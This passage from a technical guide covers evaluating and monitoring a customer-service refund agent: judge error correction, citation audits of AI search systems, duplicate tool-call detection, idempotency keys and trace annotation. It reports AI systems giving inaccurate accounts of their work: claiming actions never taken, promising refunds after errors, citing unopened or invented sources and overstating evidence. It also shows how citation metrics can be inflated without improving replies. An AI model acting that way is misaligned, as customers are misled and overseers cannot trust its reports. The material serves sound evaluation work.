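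The correction is also unreliable when the judge is barely better than chance. Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The formula divides by *J*, so a small *J* magnifies every error. In Fiedler's biology case, *J* was 0.09 for one of the two models. An impossible result is another warning sign. For example, the formula would give a true pass rate of 103% if the refund agent's judge passed every run. Zhang and colleagues likewise point out that no correction can recover a failure rate from their silent gate, because it never reports a failure.

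### Choosing runs for people to read

The shop should split its human review time between a random sample, to estimate how often the agent fails, and a targeted sample, to find failures that the team can fix.

Suppose the agent handles 7,000 requests a week and staff can read 300 of the runs. The shop picks 100 using rules that flag likely problems, such as a reopened ticket, a refusal when the customer claimed an exception, or a promised refund that is missing from the payment records. It draws the other 200 at random from the remaining 6,900. Reviewers find 40 bad runs in the targeted group and 33 in the random one.

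Pooling the two groups gives 73 bad runs out of 300, or 24%, which is too high. As with sampled traces, the shop has to weight each run by the inverse of its chance of selection. The correct estimate is the sum of *b*/*π* over all the runs reviewed, divided by 7,000, where *b* is 1 for a bad run and 0 for a good one, and *π* is the run's probability of selection. Each targeted run counts once and each random run counts 34.5 times (6,900 / 200). The estimate is (40 + 33 × 34.5) / 7,000, or about 17%.

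Unweighted pooling also makes the agent look worse when the shop improves its review. If better targeting rules found 70 bad runs the next week instead of 40, the pooled failure rate would rise to 34% even if the agent hadn't changed.

A simple text classifier can help choose the targeted runs. Advani trained one on word patterns in support conversations and compared it with the best judge. When each flagged 10% of runs for review, the classifier found 72% of the false claims of success and the judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, which is acceptable for choosing runs to review but not for triggering automatic action. The classifier also lost accuracy when moved from airline to retail conversations, and needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class to recover most of the loss.

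The labels for measuring specificity should come from the random group or a weighted combination of both groups. If the shop gathered its bad runs only from those the judge had already failed, the judge's specificity would appear to be 100%.

Reviewers also shouldn't see the judge's verdict before they give their own. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 agent runs this way. They received the same information as the judge, including a list of database changes, which is the right design for testing whether the judge reasons well. To test whether the refund agent's judge gets the right answer, reviewers should also have any payment records that the judge can't access, because otherwise the same false claim could mislead both the reviewers and the judge.

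Two people should label some of the runs independently. Zhang and colleagues report that when two annotators read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. Their raw agreement was 90%, but kappa was only 0.61. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed, so a single reviewer's count is probably too low.

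### How far to rely on judges

The main argument for automated judges is that they can grade more conversations than staff have time to read. At three minutes per conversation, reading 1,000 a day would take 50 hours of staff time. A judge can also grade things that databases don't record, such as whether the reply answered the customer's question. Using a judge also means that fewer employees have to read about customers' illnesses.

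Automated judges can miss the failures that matter most. Advani's judges counted confident language as completed work, and the ordering agent's gate let faulty orders through. Part of the reason is that teams often set judges up badly. A judge with access to the payment records can check whether a refund went out, and one with the right categories can report what it finds. Poor setup explains the gate's failures better than those of Advani's judges, which barely improved when given more information. Newer models may do better on Advani's test, but the shop would need to test them on its own conversations.

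As supporters also argue, a biased judge can still show a trend as long as its error rates hold steady. A drop in its score then means that the agent got worse, although the drop looks smaller than it is. With the refund agent's judge, a true drop of ten points appears as only 5.8, because every change is multiplied by *J*. But the judge's error rates are most likely to change just after a team changes the agent's prompt or model, which is also when teams most want to read the trend.

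A judge is therefore a reasonable way to grade claimed exceptions and unclear replies, provided people label a fresh random sample after each major change. Payment records are far better for determining whether the shop paid a refund, because checking them costs less than running a judge and is almost error-free.

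## Evidence coverage: audits of citations

Payment records can show whether the shop refunded the right amount, but not whether the agent described the policy correctly to the customer. To catch a reply that gives last year's fourteen-day limit, the shop has to compare each factual claim in the reply with the source cited for it.

### Three measures and how to inflate them

Suppose the agent's reply to the kettle customer makes five factual claims:

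| Claim | Cited source | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle arrived ten days ago | order record | yes |
| The shop accepts returns within thirty days of delivery | policy, returns section | yes |
| The shop has refunded $60 | payment record | yes |
| The return label is free | policy, delivery section | no, the section covers only outgoing parcels |
| The money will arrive within five working days | none | – |

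Four of the five claims (80%) have a citation. Evidence coverage, the share of all claims that a cited source supports, is three out of five (60%). Citation precision, the share of citations that support their claim, is three out of four (75%). When no claim has more than one citation, coverage equals the share of claims with a citation multiplied by precision (0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60).

Researchers usually call evidence coverage "citation recall". According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), Liu and colleagues introduced recall and precision for citations. Gao and colleagues then built ALCE, a 2023 benchmark that automatically tests whether a cited passage entails the claim, meaning the claim must be true if the passage is.

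A team could raise each of these figures without making the reply any better:

| Change to the reply | Claims with a citation | Evidence coverage | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Cite the policy's front page for the arrival of the money | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Remove the citation for the free label but keep the claim | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Add five obvious facts, such as the order number, with correct citations | 90% | 80% | 89% |

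Every version of the reply contains two unsupported claims, so the shop should also track the number of unsupported claims per reply. An agent can lower that number by saying less, such as by not telling the customer when the money will arrive, so a separate quality check has to test whether the reply answered the question.

### How citations go wrong

| Mismatch | Example from the refund agent | How to find it |
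|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | cites section 14 of a policy with nine sections | look up the identifier |
| The source is off the point | cites the delivery section for a claim about return labels | compare the claim with the passage |
| The source contradicts the claim | promises the money in five days, but the passage says ten | compare the claim with the passage |
| The source is outdated | cites last year's policy for a fourteen-day limit | compare the edition with the one in force |
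| The agent never opened the source | cites the current policy without retrieving it | compare the identifier with the run's tool results |

The shop should count outdated and unopened sources separately because they can still support the claims that cite them. Last year's policy fully supports the claim that customers have fourteen days, so a reply based on it can have 100% coverage and still be wrong. If a citation falls into two categories, such as an old policy that the agent never opened, the shop should count it in both.

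A claim can pass all these checks and still mislead. Suppose the agent tells the customer who was in hospital that the shop gives no refunds after thirty days, and cites the section that sets the limit. That section supports the claim, but another section makes an exception for illness.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett call this kind of overstatement "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026). They extracted the main conclusions from reports by seven AI research systems. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and counterevidence. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading. On the largest of four question sets, the share of conclusions scoring that high ranged from 27% for GPT Sol 5.6 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.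 A checker for the refund agent should likewise search the rest of the policy for exceptions whenever the agent refuses a request.

### What audits of live systems found

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a large audit of AI assistants. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of them, such as claims that weren't in the cited source or answers with no source. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%.

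The journalists found several of the mismatches described above. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini produced links to pages that didn't exist. Asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine sources, including articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support its claims.

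The study's prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which few users do. The reviewers also worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants might misrepresent. Both could have raised the error rates, but they don't explain why Gemini did so much worse than the others.

An error rate per answer also looks much worse than an error rate per claim. If each of five claims in an answer independently has a 7% chance of being unsupported, about 30% of answers (1 − 0.93^5) contain at least one unsupported claim. EBU's 31% therefore can't be compared directly with rates from audits that count claims.

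Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, did count claims. They put 303 questions to nine AI search and "deep research" systems, which search the web in many steps and write long reports. A model then judged about 80,000 pairs of a statement and a source. Let *C* be 1 when the statement cites the source and 0 otherwise, and let *S* be 1 when the source supports the statement and 0 otherwise. Summing over all pairs in an answer gives two measures:

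citation accuracy = Σ *C* × *S* / Σ *C*

citation thoroughness = Σ *C* × *S* / Σ *S*

Accuracy is another name for citation precision. Thoroughness is the share of pairs in which a source supports a statement that the answer actually cites. In one example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, and there are ten supporting pairs. Accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. High thoroughness matters little for the refund agent, since one good citation per claim is enough. But checking every pair helps with diagnosis, because it separates claims that have no evidence from claims whose evidence the agent had but didn't cite.

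As of August 2025, citation accuracy ranged from 31% for GPT-5's ordinary web search to 79% for its deep research mode. The share of relevant statements that no listed source supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's.

The figure for Perplexity is hard to believe. Its answers averaged about six citations, 58% of them accurate, so a typical answer had three or four accurate citations. Yet the audit's other figures imply that only about one answer in six contained a relevant statement with any support. Both could be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the audit classed as irrelevant. *DeepTRACE* also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its results table and 40.3% in its text. The audit is good evidence that many citations failed, but a poor basis for ranking the systems.

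Checking whether a link works is much easier than judging whether the cited page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested about 23,000 links from ten systems and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of all links were dead, and 3% to 13% of all links were dead and had no archived copy. The pages with no archived copy probably never existed, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed.

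The archive check also helps show why links are dead. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research system had archived copies, so the system had probably found real pages that later disappeared. None of the dead links from four other OpenAI models had archived copies, which suggests that those models were making up addresses. Operators can address vanished pages with a fresher search index and invented addresses with a rule that restricts citations to retrieved pages.

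All ten systems are now old, but somewhat newer models had similar problems. On a separate set of expert questions, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links and 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were dead. When Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch gave these two models and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in the models' final answers fell below 1%. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

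A working link doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. It cites SourceCheckup, a test of medical answers, which found that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model could retrieve documents.

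*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited the sources that four AI search engines cited when answering 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection tool classified about 16% of the unique cited sources as AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, and AI-written text can be accurate. But if a shop's agent cites a help article that another model drafted from old support tickets, the citation may only repeat that model's error.

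*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of research systems, found no benchmark that checks the full chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability. Each of these audits therefore leaves part of the chain untested, even when an agent scores well.

The refund agent should do much better than these systems because it works from one policy and a few databases instead of the whole web. The shop should treat even one invented policy section as a bug, though a 10% rate of invented sources might be typical of a web research system.

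### Where citations get lost

When several agents pass notes to one another, a claim can lose its citation on the way to the reader. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced this in three open-source research systems by checking each agent's output against the text that the same agent had received. They distinguished four errors:

- Hallucination: nothing in the agent's input fully supports the sentence.
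- Reliance on uncited input: the sentence is faithful to the input, but the input had no citation.
- Uncited output: the input had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- Insufficient citations: the agent kept some of the citations it needed and dropped others.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of this agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. AI-Q's search agent made mistakes in 62% of sampled sentences when it summarised all the documents returned by a search. Search agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% of sentences in one system and 15% in another.

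Hirsch and colleagues then made two changes: they told the final agent to avoid uncited information, and they gave it original passages instead of other agents' notes. These changes raised coverage by about five points. The tests used only 20 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the changes are easy to copy. If one of the shop's agents looks up the policy and another writes the reply, the second agent should receive the policy passage itself and its identifier.

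### Supporting a claim and being the source of it

A customer who follows a citation wants to know whether the source supports the claim. To find out why the agent made the claim, an engineer needs to know which text the model used, and it may not be the cited source.

Suppose the agent tells customers they have 30 days and cites the current policy, but takes the number from an old example in its prompt. The claim is true and the citation supports it. When the shop extends the limit to 45 days, the agent keeps saying 30. Coverage would have been perfect until then, even though the agent was never reading the policy.

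Research agents often cite pages they haven't opened. In the smoothing study, GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Each model wrote 65 reports, and in more than 40 of them it opened none of the pages it cited. Search results include excerpts, so the models may have relied on those. But Luna's excerpts had a median length of only 585 characters, and an excerpt can support a claim while omitting a qualification in the next paragraph.

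Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether more reading would help. They gave both models the full text of the documents that their earlier reports had cited, turned off web search and had them write the reports again. The table gives the share of conclusions that the judge scored 3 or more:

| Condition | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search, with instructions to match claims to the evidence | 26% | 44% |
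| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents, with the same instructions | 12% | 25% |

The full documents helped most when the prompt also included an instruction to match claims to the evidence. A team that sees many overstated claims should therefore change both the prompt and the source material the agent receives.

Models sometimes add citations after drafting an answer. In the link-checking experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer first and checked the links in a separate turn. Any replacement page it found during that check probably didn't inform the first draft, even if the page fully supports the claim. The citation still helps the reader, but an engineer can't use it to determine where the claim came from.

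A simple rule can reject sources that the agent never received. *Wayfinder* (2026), which describes a system that learns from its agent's citations, accepts a citation only if the document's identifier appears in the tool results of the same run:

verified citations = cited documents ∩ retrieved documents

The refund agent could apply this rule before sending every reply. The rule shows that a document was available to the model, but not that the model used it. A list of citations also doesn't show everything the model read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of retrieval, since AI search systems also visit pages they don't cite. For example, the refund agent might refuse a customer because of an internal fraud note and cite only the returns policy. The reply would then omit the real reason, which an engineer could find only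 in the trace.

The shop can test whether the agent actually uses the policy it cites in a copy of the system with no real customers. It changes the limit in the policy from thirty days to twenty and submits a request from day 25. An agent that relies on the policy should refuse and quote twenty days. If it still quotes thirty, it took the number from somewhere else. The shop should repeat the test several times. Deleting the policy would be a weaker test, since the agent could find the same rule in another document and give the same answer. The test is too expensive to run for every reply but worth running after each change of model or prompt.

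### Checking citations in production

1. Record what each search returned. OpenTelemetry's optional list of retrieved documents should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document. The named fields don't include the edition or the passage, so the shop has to add both. Without the passage, a checker has to search the whole document and may find support in a paragraph that the model never received. Passages from old support tickets belong in the restricted store.

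2. Split the reply into claims. Each claim should make sense alone, so "it arrived ten days ago" becomes "the kettle in order 4417 arrived ten days before the request." The splitting rules need a version number because they affect the score. If a new rule splits one of the three supported claims in the kettle reply into two supported claims, coverage rises from 60% to 67% without any change to the reply.

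3. Match each claim to its cited passage. Software checks that the source exists, that the run retrieved it and that its edition is in force. If a claim has no citation, the software searches the other passages from the same run. When it finds support there, the agent only failed to cite its evidence. When it finds none, the claim may be invented.

4. Test support. Software can compare dates, amounts and time limits directly with the records. An automated judge handles the remaining claims and chooses between "supports", "contradicts" and "says nothing about it". A contradiction is more urgent, because the customer has probably received false information.

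5. Send doubtful cases to people. These include contradictions, verdicts with low confidence and refusals where the policy has a relevant exception. As with whole runs, reviewers should also read a random sample of the claims that passed.

The shop should calculate coverage over many real runs, not a single pass through a few test questions. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* points out that citation studies tend to treat each answer as a reliable measurement without testing whether the system would cite the same sources on another run.

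### How often support checkers are wrong

Three of the studies above compared their automated checkers with people:

| Study | What the checker judged | Items people labelled | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | whether a web page supports a statement | 100 | correlation of 0.62 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | which citation error a sentence contains, if any | 50 | 76% exact, kappa 0.62 |
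| Singha Roy and colleagues | how far a conclusion overstates its evidence | 73 | 56% exact, 93% within one point |

People also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Two annotators gave the same smoothing score to 58% of conclusions, barely more than the judge's 56% agreement with one of them. In the study of citation errors, pairs of annotators reached a kappa of 0.71 before a third person settled their disagreements. Part of the checkers' apparent error is therefore uncertainty about the right answer. The samples are also small. With 50 sentences, 76% agreement is compatible with a true rate from 63% to 86%.

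When the smoothing judge gave a conclusion a score of 3 or more, the human annotator did the same only 62% of the time. If alerts relied on such a judge, reviewers would spend more than a third of their time on false alarms. The other two comparisons don't separate false alarms from missed errors, so the shop needs to measure both on its own labelled claims and correct its coverage figure as it would for any other judge.

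The refund agent's checker has an easier task, because policy passages are short and most claims are simple. At 1,000 replies a day with five claims each, it checks 5,000 claims. If three claims in each reply are a date, a time limit and an amount, software can check those directly, which leaves 2,000 for the judge. If nearly all of these are correct, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of correct claims would send staff about 100 false alarms a day.

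Many of those claims will repeat, however. Once a reviewer confirms that the policy supports "the return label is free", the shop can store that verdict with the exact wording, the supporting passage and the policy edition, and reuse it for later replies. When a new edition comes out, the shop should cancel every stored verdict based on the old edition and have the checker test those sentences again. Sentences that fail are old rules the agent is still repeating to customers.

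## Tool behaviour: annotated traces and fault injection

A reply can pass every citation check even though the agent paid the refund twice. To catch that, the shop has to examine the tool calls. Eight kinds of failure are worth counting:

| Failure | Example from the refund agent | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | issues store credit instead of a refund | a successful span for a tool that doesn't fit the request |
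| Invalid arguments | leaves out the reason code | an error on the tool span, unless the tool fills in a default |
| Error ignored | the refund fails, and the reply promises the money anyway | an error span, then a final message with no retry or handover |
| Result misread | takes the order date for the delivery date | a successful lookup, then a decision that contradicts its result |
| Needed call omitted | refuses without looking up the policy | no policy span |
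| Action claimed but never made | says it has cancelled the order | no span that matches the claim |
| Duplicate call | looks up the same order again | two matching spans with no relevant change in between |
| Loop | alternates between the order and the policy until it hits a limit | a repeating sequence of spans |

Calls that a guardrail blocks belong in a separate count, since the tool never ran.

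Software can find errors and repeated calls from the spans alone, but to find omitted calls it also needs a list of required ones. The refund agent, for example, must look up the order and search the policy before any decision, and call the refund tool before promising money. The rate of invalid arguments is a share of calls to a tool, but an omitted call has no span, so its rate has to be a share of runs.

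Agents sometimes announce a tool call and never make it. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a collection of annotated traces, includes an agent that said it would now call its search agent, but its code only printed the task on the screen. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls into its messages as ordinary text in about 1.8 turns per trial, and the surrounding program never ran them. A team can catch these unexecuted calls by searching the agent's messages for tool-call syntax.

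### Detecting duplicates and loops

A duplicate call repeats an earlier call in the same run with equivalent arguments and no relevant change in between. A program can look for duplicates as follows:

1. Put the arguments in a standard form. Sort the fields by name, write amounts and dates in one format, fill in default values, and drop fields that change on every attempt, such as a request identifier. `{"order": "4417", "amount": 60}` and `{"amount": "60.00", "order": 4417}` then become the same text.
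2. Compute a fingerprint from the tool's name and the standardised arguments, with a keyed hash so that nobody can guess the order number.
3. Search the run's earlier calls for the same fingerprint.
4. If there is a match, check whether anything relevant has changed since the earlier call.
5. Count reads and writes separately. A repeated read wastes time and tokens, but a repeated write may have paid somebody twice and should trigger an alert.

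Step 4 also works differently for reads and writes. The agent has good reason to repeat a read if the earlier one failed, if the agent has since changed the record, or if the data is old enough to be out of date. Repeating a write is justified only if the earlier attempt had no effect and can't still have one, or if the service will recognise the repeat. In one run, the results might look like this:

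| Call | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order(4417)` | success | first call |
| `get_policy(returns)` | success | first call |
| `look_up_order(4417)` | success | duplicate read |
| `issue_refund(4417, 60)` | timeout | first call |
| `look_up_order(4417)` | success | justified, since the refund may have changed the order |
| `issue_refund(4417, 60)` | success | possible double payment |

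The shop has to decide which of each tool's arguments to include in the fingerprint. If the refund tool takes a free-text reason, the model will probably word it differently the second time and the fingerprints won't match, so the shop should leave the reason out. For an email, it has to include the text. Li attached a list of identifying fields to every tool in the sandbox of simulated services described earlier. The shop also needs a cruder rule that flags any order with more than one refund call, because an agent that refunds $30 and then $60 produces two different fingerprints.

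Checking for repeated tool calls with identical arguments finds few loops. In Kraishan's experiment, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after a fault in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but they used the same arguments each time in only 0.8% to 1.8% of trials. Most of these sequences were retries with changed arguments, which are often sensible.

Repetition is also a weak sign that a run will fail. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that investigate problems, step repetition was common in both successful and failed runs. For Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Incorrect verification was a much better indicator, occurring in 14% of successful runs and 66% of failed ones.

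A loop detector should therefore look for a lack of progress. One workable rule is to flag a run when its last six calls contain at most two distinct pairs of fingerprint and result. Polling a slow payment would trip this rule, so the shop should exempt status checks and limit their number instead. Loops can also involve several agents. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes agents that keep delegating a task to new subagents until they hit a depth limit or a timeout. A call limit eventually stops any loop, and the shop should count how often runs reach it, since each such run has also cost money.

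### A refund whose confirmation goes missing

Suppose the shop's refund tool pays every request it receives. If the confirmation of the $60 kettle refund gets lost and the agent retries after the timeout, the customer receives $120.

Checking the payment records before retrying often prevents this. When a check could reveal the first attempt, Li found that frontier models instructed to act exactly once duplicated a write in only 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for weaker models. But when the first request was still being processed, the same models duplicated it in 56% of episodes. They checked, found nothing and tried again, and then the original request also went through. Newer models are better at this but still unreliable. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) cites Li's results for these late requests, including duplicate rates of 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for GPT-6 Astra.

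Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. In one situation, the payment service never received the request. In another, the request is stuck in a queue and will go through in an hour. The payment records are empty in both, so the agent can't tell them apart. An agent that always completes the refund in the first situation has to retry at some point, say after ten minutes. It will then do the same in the second, and the customer will get two payments. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum processing time. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour per episode worked less well than the remedy payment companies use.

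That remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeat:

1. Before the first attempt, the shop's program creates a key for this refund and saves it.
2. It sends the refund request with the key.
3. The payment service pays $60 and stores the key with the result. The network loses the reply.
4. The program sends the request again with the same key.
5. The payment service finds the key, pays nothing, and returns the stored result.

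If the first request is still in the queue at step 4, the first copy to arrive gets paid and the other has no effect. When Li let every write in the sandbox accept a key, agents attached one in 98% of episodes and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had either sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried.

Liu and colleagues give a precise rule for when a retry is justified. Let *W* be the set of all situations consistent with what the agent has seen:

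retry allowed = (same valid key) or (in every situation in *W*, the first attempt has ended and had no effect)

A timeout followed by an empty payment record doesn't meet the second condition, because *W* still includes the request in the queue.

The shop's program should attach the key, so that the model can't choose a wrong one. Liu and colleagues showed models the valid key and an extra, invalid one. When the prompt called the extra key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", Luna did so in 39 of 40. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The test covered four software tasks and a handful of phrasings, but attaching the key in the program takes only a few lines of code and avoids the risk.

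The key also has to stay the same for as long as a retry is possible. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds it from the agent, the action, the arguments and a time interval. With ten-minute intervals, a retry one minute after the first attempt has a one-in-ten chance of falling into the next interval and getting a new key, in which case the customer would receive a second payment. A key based on the order, the item and the number of the approved refund avoids this and still allows a second, legitimate refund on the same order. Services eventually discard keys. In the contract that Liu and colleagues simulated, a key lasts 24 hours, so anyone who retries the next day needs to check the payment records first.

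### What to record when a key prevents the duplicate

An idempotency key stops the second payment, but the shop can't tell from it whether the first one went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) separated these two problems by building one agent program and switching off its safeguards in turn. The full version recorded each action before sending it, used keys, and checked the target system after a failure.

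When Xu dropped or delayed the target's reply, the three simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version never did. The simpler versions avoided a duplicate in the other 34 only because the target rejected a status change that had already happened. A refund tool could use a similar safeguard and pay only if the order's status is "not refunded".

Switching off only the check after a failure caused no duplicates, but in all 100 trials on Linux, the program couldn't determine whether the action had happened. When the action records were removed, the target carried out an action that the program's own records didn't show as finished. This happened in all 170 trials that tested for it. Xu built both the program and the target, and the thousands of trials reuse 24 cases, so these counts clearly show how the failures happen but don't predict failure rates elsewhere.

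For the kettle refund, the record should include at least this:

| Moment | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before sending | order pseudonym, amount, pseudonym of the key, status "sending" |
| First attempt times out | attempt 1, error type `timeout`, outcome "unknown" |
| Second attempt returns | attempt 2, same key, "stored result returned" |
| Check against the payment service | one payment of $60, its reference, outcome "paid" |

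The most important entry is "unknown". Many programs would record the timeout as a failed refund, which would be wrong here and could lead the agent to pay again. An alert for any refund that stays "unknown" for more than an hour would give staff a short list to check by hand.

These entries also belong in the shop's own database, since telemetry can disappear in a crash. The full version of Xu's program ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest one, but it still completed three actions per second on the slower of the two test machines, far more than a shop with 1,000 refund requests a day needs. Deciding what to do when the record can't be saved is harder. Xu's program did not mark such actions as complete, and 75 of 100 stayed unresolved. For a $60 refund, the shop could reasonably save the first entry before any money moves and let staff resolve the rest later.

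### What annotated traces contain

Researchers read traces and label the errors to find out which tool failures occur without fault injection. Deshpande and colleagues' TRAIL collection has 148 traces from two agents, one that researches questions on the web and one that fixes software. Four annotators found 841 errors, nearly six per trace. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the errors, while system errors such as rate limits were rare.

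In TRAIL, reviewers checked 63 of the traces and changed the labels on 5.3% to 5.6% of the spans. These figures don't show how often two people working separately would mark the same span, because a reviewer who sees someone else's label is likely to accept a debatable one. Repeated tool calls were among the labels that reviewers changed most often, which suggests that people disagree about when a repeat is wasteful. Labelling and checking took nearly two hours per trace.

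*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covered more traces with less human reading. Its taxonomy, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure and is based on seven frameworks for building teams of agents. Three people labelled the same 15 traces, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.88. A model then labelled all 1,642 traces, and its agreement with people was 0.77. Step repetition accounted for 15.7% of the failures.

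The shop can use the taxonomies as a checklist of what to count, but neither set of percentages predicts how its own agent will behave. Deshpande and colleagues gave the software agent output limits and other constraints to provoke errors, which probably raised the share of broken instructions. Both TRAIL agents ran on models from early 2025. In MAST, the shares vary between frameworks, and some failures depend on the design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that step repetition, as MAST defines it, requires a shared process and doesn't arise when each agent keeps its own context. All of these traces also come from benchmark tasks that researchers chose, and customers bring a different mix.

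The shop can get its own shares by reading its failed runs, and it doesn't need many to start. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) drew random samples from 3,211 failed runs to see how soon each kind of failure appeared. Fifty runs were enough to find all 11 broader categories and 81% of the 26 detailed ones. Finding 99% of the detailed categories took 2,000 runs, and misread tool output was among the rarest. A team that finds no misread results in 50 traces therefore can't conclude that its agent never misreads them.

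### How well models find the faulty step

At two hours per trace, labelling by hand is too slow for daily use. In 2025 the best model that Deshpande and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified both the place and the type of an error with only 11% accuracy. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, got far better results on the same traces by having GPT-5.4 judge one span at a time. The table gives the share of flagged spans that the annotators had also marked. The top row follows from TRAIL's own span counts:

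| Method | Web research traces | Software traces |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every span | 39% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole trace | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 judges each span | 82% | 86% |

When GPT-5.4 read whole traces, it did worse than a program that flags everything. It was much better at naming the kinds of error in a trace, so its main difficulty was probably matching errors to the right spans. The span-by-span result is impressive, but the measure excludes errors the judge never flagged, so 82% doesn't mean it found 82% of the errors. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software.

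They also found faults in TRAIL's labels. In one trace, an agent called a scrolling tool with malformed arguments in four consecutive steps. The annotators assigned the error to the tool span in two of the steps and to the model span in the other two. A team that labels its own traces should decide beforehand which span to assign such errors to. The model span makes more sense when the model wrote the bad arguments, because the fix belongs there.

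Judging spans separately also misses problems that are visible only across several steps. In one web research trace, it caught the malformed arguments and an invented answer but missed the poor search and the repeated calls. The duplicate detector above can catch the repeated calls with almost no extra compute.

Finding the step that made a run fail is harder than finding an error somewhere in it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. The usual test set is Who&When, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes as 184 failed runs by teams of agents. In *DeFA* (2026), a baseline that works through each run step by step identified the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases, depending on the model, and came within three steps in about 60%. A three-step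 margin is still useful in a 60-step trace, but it covers most of the refund agent's seven-step run.

A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, contains failures with a known cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators took successful runs, inserted one error in each, and kept the 12,326 that failed as a result. This avoids arguments about which step was to blame, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's own, as they were in Mohammadi's support-desk experiment.

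### Planting faults in the tools

In fault injection, researchers break a tool on purpose and watch how the agent behaves and what its telemetry records. Seyedghorban and colleagues built a tracing program that can make a tool time out, disappear or return malformed output. It marks the affected span, so an engineer can compare a faulty run with a normal one.

Their published test, however, only added one-second delays, either to a model call or to a message between two agents, and used none of these tool faults. In a simple two-agent program, the delay lengthened the run by 1.1 to 1.3 seconds on average. In ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, it lengthened the run by an average of 48 seconds when added to a model call and 59 seconds when added to a message. The medians were about 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very long runs drove the averages.

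One second of waiting is unlikely to have caused a minute of extra work. ChatDev's runs probably vary a lot anyway, and comparing normal runs with one another would have shown how much. The traces showed where the extra time went, but engineers still had to compare them by hand to find out why.

Kraishan did measure this background variation, and it was large. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The experiment put six models through 1,920 trials on 24 tasks, with one fault per faulty trial:

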